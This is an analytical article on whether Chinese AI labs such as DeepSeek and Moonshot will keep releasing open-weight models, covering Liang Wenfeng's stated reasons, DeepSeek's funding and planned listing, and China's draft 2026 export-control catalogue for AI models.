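Liang defended openness in a July 2024 interview with An Yong, an outlet belonging to the Chinese media company 36Kr. The interview took place shortly after DeepSeek's open V2 model had made the company famous, according to MR Online, which published an English translation. Liang said DeepSeek lost little by publishing code and papers, because technologists find it rewarding when others follow their work. "Open-source is cultural, not just commercial," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025), and he added that it attracts talent.

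In 2026 Liang explained himself again at a meeting with investors in DeepSeek. A journalist at the state-owned outlet Yicai obtained a transcript and reported on it in 刘 (2026), *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*. DeepSeek did not respond when Yicai asked it to confirm the contents. According to the transcript, Liang said that DeepSeek's strongest models would very probably remain open. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* (2026) also described this as likely rather than promised.

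Liang also made a commercial argument for releasing the weights. Anyone can download them, but few companies are willing and able to do the extensive engineering needed to run a large model as cheaply as DeepSeek does. DeepSeek can therefore charge for its own service while giving the model away. It aims to recover the cost of a batch of servers in about ten months, which it considers a reasonable profit. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026), a Hangzhou newspaper's account of the meeting, adds that the published models are identical to the ones DeepSeek runs itself.

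Liang told the investors that keeping the team together was the one interest DeepSeek could not compromise on. He also said that releasing models openly gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together. If he is right, an order to close the models could make researchers more eager to leave, while the travel limits seem intended to keep them from leaving. Officials who want to keep talent in China therefore have a reason to let the open releases continue.

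### Outside money and the planned listing

DeepSeek is partly state-owned, as Graylin says, but the state's stake is too small to give it much power as a shareholder. Liang once stood for "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", according to a transcript published by Sinocism. DeepSeek has given up at least the first of these, raising about 51 billion yuan in a round that closed in June 2026. Liang himself contributed about 20 billion yuan and Tencent about 10 billion. The state AI fund put in roughly 980 million, according to Yicai. That was less than 2% of the round and, at the reported valuation, bought well under 1% of the company.

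The other investors also have little power. Most of them hold their shares through partnerships that Liang controls, and Huxiu reports that they have no votes and can't sell for five years. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, also concluded that the deal strengthened Liang's control. One investor told Yicai that it had declined to take part because DeepSeek disclosed too little, including about how it would make money and how investors could cash out. Those who did invest presumably understood these limits.

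DeepSeek's second funding round was much larger. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report in October that DeepSeek had completed the round and raised nearly twice its initial target. The Chinese magazine article *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026) put the sum at 100 billion yuan but treated the deal as not yet closed. At the reported valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the investment, the new investors would receive roughly a sixth of the company. DeepSeek reportedly plans to file for a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market by the end of 2026 and to start trading in 2027.

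A stock market listing could change DeepSeek's interests more than the private rounds did. In the first seven months of 2026 the company had revenue of about 475 million yuan and a net loss of about 715 million, according to The Information. Public shareholders may ask why a company that needs so much computing power gives away its main product. But the STAR Market accepts unprofitable companies, so DeepSeek would not have to close its models to qualify. Some of its new backers make chips or build applications and could gain from open models. 孔 also notes that since news of the fundraising broke in April, DeepSeek's official WeChat account had posted only about models, open source and technical reports.

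Liang told investors that open source was the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size. But DeepSeek is growing quickly. It had about 300 employees when it advertised some 150 new positions in a single team. Liang could change his mind about open source for business reasons even if the state still favoured openness.

He also cannot bind the state. In October 2026, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek had registered under new export rules and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). This is encouraging for people who want more open models, but if DeepSeek now needs such rights from the government, the government can also refuse to grant them.

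## The 2026 export rules and what the labs have released

DeepSeek registered under a planned revision of China's export catalogue. The catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which companies may not export, and restricted ones, which they may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions in Announcement No. 48 of the Ministry of Commerce (2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The revision would prohibit 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26.

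The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Whether the ministries have since issued a final version is unconfirmed, so the licensing rules described here come from the draft.

The draft probably grew out of the talks that Reuters reported in July. Officials began work on it in the first half of 2026 and revised some AI entries after hearing from companies, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. For open-weight models, the ministries chose something close to the lightest option listed in Gradient Flow's July article *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*.

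### Which models the draft covers

Yuyuan Tantian gave three examples of the draft's numerical thresholds: training that takes more than 10^26 computing operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and capability among the world's top ten. It did not explain whether meeting one of these is enough to bring a model under the controls.

This matters because a model can be far above one threshold and far below another. Chinese labs rely heavily on designs that activate only some of a model's parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), as Kyle Chan explained in written testimony to a US congressional committee in April 2026. Moonshot's first Kimi K2 model, released in July 2025, had about 1 trillion parameters, but it used only 32 billion at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per active parameter for each training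 token, which gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for Kimi K2. The model had half the parameters needed to reach the draft's threshold but only 3% of the compute.

The top-ten threshold depends on which ranking officials use, and it moves whenever a rival releases a better model. A lab may not know before a release whether its model is in the top ten.

A model of any size can fall under the export rules because of its training data. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the draft would prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", the class that Chinese law ties most closely to national security, and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", the class below it. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports a ban on models trained on key sensitive data. Labs rarely publish their training data, so outsiders would find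 it hard to check whether a refusal on these grounds was justified.

The cyber entries could matter more for future releases. The draft would prohibit exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to the commerce ministry's answers to reporters. A general-purpose model good enough at programming might do both. If officials classed such a model as prohibited technology, its developer could not get an export licence. The ministry did not explain how it would classify such a model.

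### The gap before a first release

Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, because the ministry doesn't count these as technology exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, notes that this could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of sensitive transfers. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, though they could get one automatically in lower-risk cases, such as when they use their own overseas cloud.

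The draft also excludes technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This exclusion covers models that labs have already published, but a new model isn't public until its developer releases it. The first release of a restricted model would therefore be a controlled export, though later downloads would not be.

The ministry proposes to deal with this through automatic licences for open-source releases, which Xinhua, reporting the ministry's answers, describes as approval more or less on declaration. This would be much faster than the ordinary procedure. China's 2001 regulation on technology trade gave officials 30 working days to review an export application and another 15 to decide on the licence once the exporter had signed a contract.

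Even an automatic licence requires a lab to tell the ministry what it is about to release. Officials could then deny automatic licensing to a model that worried them, but only before its release, because afterwards the weights would be public and outside the catalogue.

The draft is stricter about some private transfers than about publication. A lab would apparently need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers, but would get an automatic one to post the same weights for everyone. Rules meant mainly to keep Chinese models from foreigners would be unlikely to favour publication, so the ministry's stated support for open source seems to have shaped them. But API access needs no licence, which gives labs a small new reason to keep their weights closed.

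Like China's draft, the US AI diffusion rule of January 2025 used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it controlled only unpublished weights. China's draft would also cover open releases, even if officials approved every one. The Trump administration abandoned the US rule in May 2025.

### Registration, and the first two companies

The licensing rules won't apply until the revised catalogue takes effect, but the registration requirement took effect on 16 October. In the meantime, companies must register on the commerce ministry's website before they export any technology in the draft. They must do so when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. A sale like that of Manus could fall under the rule on foreign control. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out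 that the requirement also covers exports already under way, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

Open release presumably counts as licensing for use abroad, because an open licence lets foreigners use the technology, but the announcement doesn't list it as a separate case. The registration form has fields for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, which suit a sale to a known customer much better than a free download. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered.

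Late on 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) repeated the news the same night. Stan's English report said the companies had obtained "rights", but the Chinese text describes a procedure they completed and doesn't mention the government granting any rights. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of a permission system than the English wording suggests.

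Both companies finished the procedure within a week of the announcement, so it was evidently quick. MiniMax's registration covered some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to Cailianshe's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), so companies can register before a launch. An unnamed analyst told Cailianshe that some foreign customers had been holding back because of the legal risk, and that a working procedure would reassure them. The founder of a startup that sells AI abroad welcomed an end to guesswork about the rules, but some guesswork remains because companies still classify their own technology. Yuyuan Tantian reported that they wanted clearer instructions.

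### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test because it has about 2.8 trillion parameters, 40% more than the draft's threshold of 2 trillion. Moonshot announced the model in late October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November, 19 days after the registration requirement took effect. As with Kimi K2, the parameter count doesn't show whether the model also exceeded 10^26 operations.

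If the parameter threshold alone triggers the duty to register, Moonshot had to register before the release. There is no confirmation that it did. Yuyuan Tantian named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, but that was before Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot may have registered without announcing it, or concluded that the draft did not cover its model.

The interim rules did not stop Moonshot from releasing a very large open model. The release doesn't show how licensing will work, because Moonshot needed no licence while the catalogue was still a draft. The short wait between the announcement and the weights isn't evidence of official review, since labs often offer a model online before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July.

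### Releases since March 2025

The table shows the main releases by four labs since The Information reported the travel limits at DeepSeek. It leaves out smaller models and minor updates.

| Developer | Main models released with open weights | Leading models kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3-0324 (March 2025), R1-0528 (May 2025), V3.1 (August 2025), V3.2 (December 2025), V4 (April 2026) | None known |
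| Alibaba | Qwen3 (April 2025), top Qwen 3.8 model (2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), top Qwen 3.6 model (spring 2026) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November 2025), K2.5 (January 2026), K2.6 (April 2026), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | None known |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September 2025), GLM-4.7 (December 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.2 (mid-2026) | One model (by April 2026) |

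DeepSeek released V3-0324 ten days after the passport story. Moonshot published Kimi K3 two months after Bloomberg reported that AI staff needed approval to travel, and less than three weeks after Reuters reported the talks on overseas access. The best-known threat to K3 after its release was a possible US ban. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes the argument in Silicon Valley over whether Washington should ban such models.

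The timing of closed models doesn't match the tightening of state control. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025, before most of the reported measures, and released those of its top Qwen 3.8 model in 2026, when controls on staff were stricter. A state campaign against open weights would probably have produced the opposite order. This evidence is limited, however, because nearly all of these releases came before the draft catalogue.

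### Papers and software

DeepSeek has also kept publishing its methods. In September 2025 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed article on R1, with details missing from the original paper released that January. For example, DeepSeek disclosed that turning its base model into R1 cost about $294,000 in training, not counting the cost of the base model. In January 2026 it expanded the original paper from 22 pages to 86.

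On 20 October 2026, four days after the draft catalogue came out, Yicai reported that DeepSeek had fully opened DeepInfer, the in-house software it uses to run its models. DeepSeek also published earnings figures, which Yicai put at $38 an hour per chip. Liang had told investors that few companies could run a large model as cheaply as DeepSeek, so the release gave competitors some of the knowledge behind that advantage. The release seems inconsistent with DeepSeek being under orders to protect its know-how.

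These examples come from an unusually open company and don't show whether other labs are disclosing less than before. Such a decline would be harder to notice than missing weights, because readers can't tell what a lab has left out of a technical report.

The draft is also less clear about papers than about weights. It doesn't cover technology that researchers have already published, but the ministry's list of cases eligible for automatic licences mentions only open-source releases and joint research, not the first publication of a paper. The list was illustrative, so papers may qualify too. If they don't, a lab could find it easier to release a restricted model than to publish a paper explaining how it built one.

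### Formality or brake

Those who expect openness to last can see the new licences as a formality. Xu said that export control in most cases does not mean a ban, and analysts quoted by Global Times, a state newspaper, said companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The quick registrations and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro support this view so far.

Catherine Thorbecke is more cautious. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), she argues that Beijing is not stopping the outflow of open models but is making clear that it can. The draft fits this view well, because requiring labs to declare each restricted release gives officials a chance to object, even if they rarely do. Her view also explains why a run of approvals wouldn't settle the argument, since a government that blocked only the most dangerous model would have approved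 everything before it.

The companies' experience so far reveals little about that power. Registration only requires them to provide information, and nobody has yet applied under the new entries for a licence, which officials would have to decide whether to grant. State media also have much more reason to publicise companies that got through smoothly than any that did not. The first real evidence will be how long a lab waits for a licence for a model that worries officials.

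### From people to models

Under the draft, each technology added to the catalogue would widen the grounds for exit bans, so controls on technology would make it easier to restrict staff. Pessimists expect the reverse, that controls on staff will spread to models. DeepSeek could get an automatic licence to publish a method, but one of its engineers would break the law by describing that method to a foreign company the week before.

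After publication, the engineer could discuss the method freely, because the catalogue does not cover public technology. Open releases therefore leave fewer secrets for the travel controls to protect, and both policies can continue.

### Why a lab might withhold a model

If a Chinese lab stops releasing its best weights, the simplest explanation will often be commercial. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users, so a lab that already has enough users has less reason to continue.

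A chip shortage can delay a new model by slowing its training, and it can force a lab to limit its online service or raise the price. It is a poor explanation for withholding a finished model, since outside hosts can serve users instead. Graylin, quoted in the Asia Society account, thought the scarcity had become "a managed condition rather than a crisis" by July 2026. DeepSeek cut its prices by up to 60% that September, which a company desperately short of capacity would be unlikely to do.

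In the most common case, when a lab keeps its weights private and sells API access, state pressure would be hard to distinguish from commercial motives. A lab might do this to earn more revenue or because it had failed to get an export licence, since the draft allows API access. State pressure would be easier to infer if a lab gave its weights to Chinese customers but refused foreign ones who were willing to pay, with no obvious business reason. It would also be easier to infer if several labs with different business models withheld models just above the draft's thresholds while still releasing those just below. Some labs could have technical reasons to stay under 2 trillion parameters, but a sudden cluster of models just below that size after the rules took effect would suggest that labs were trying to avoid the ministry.
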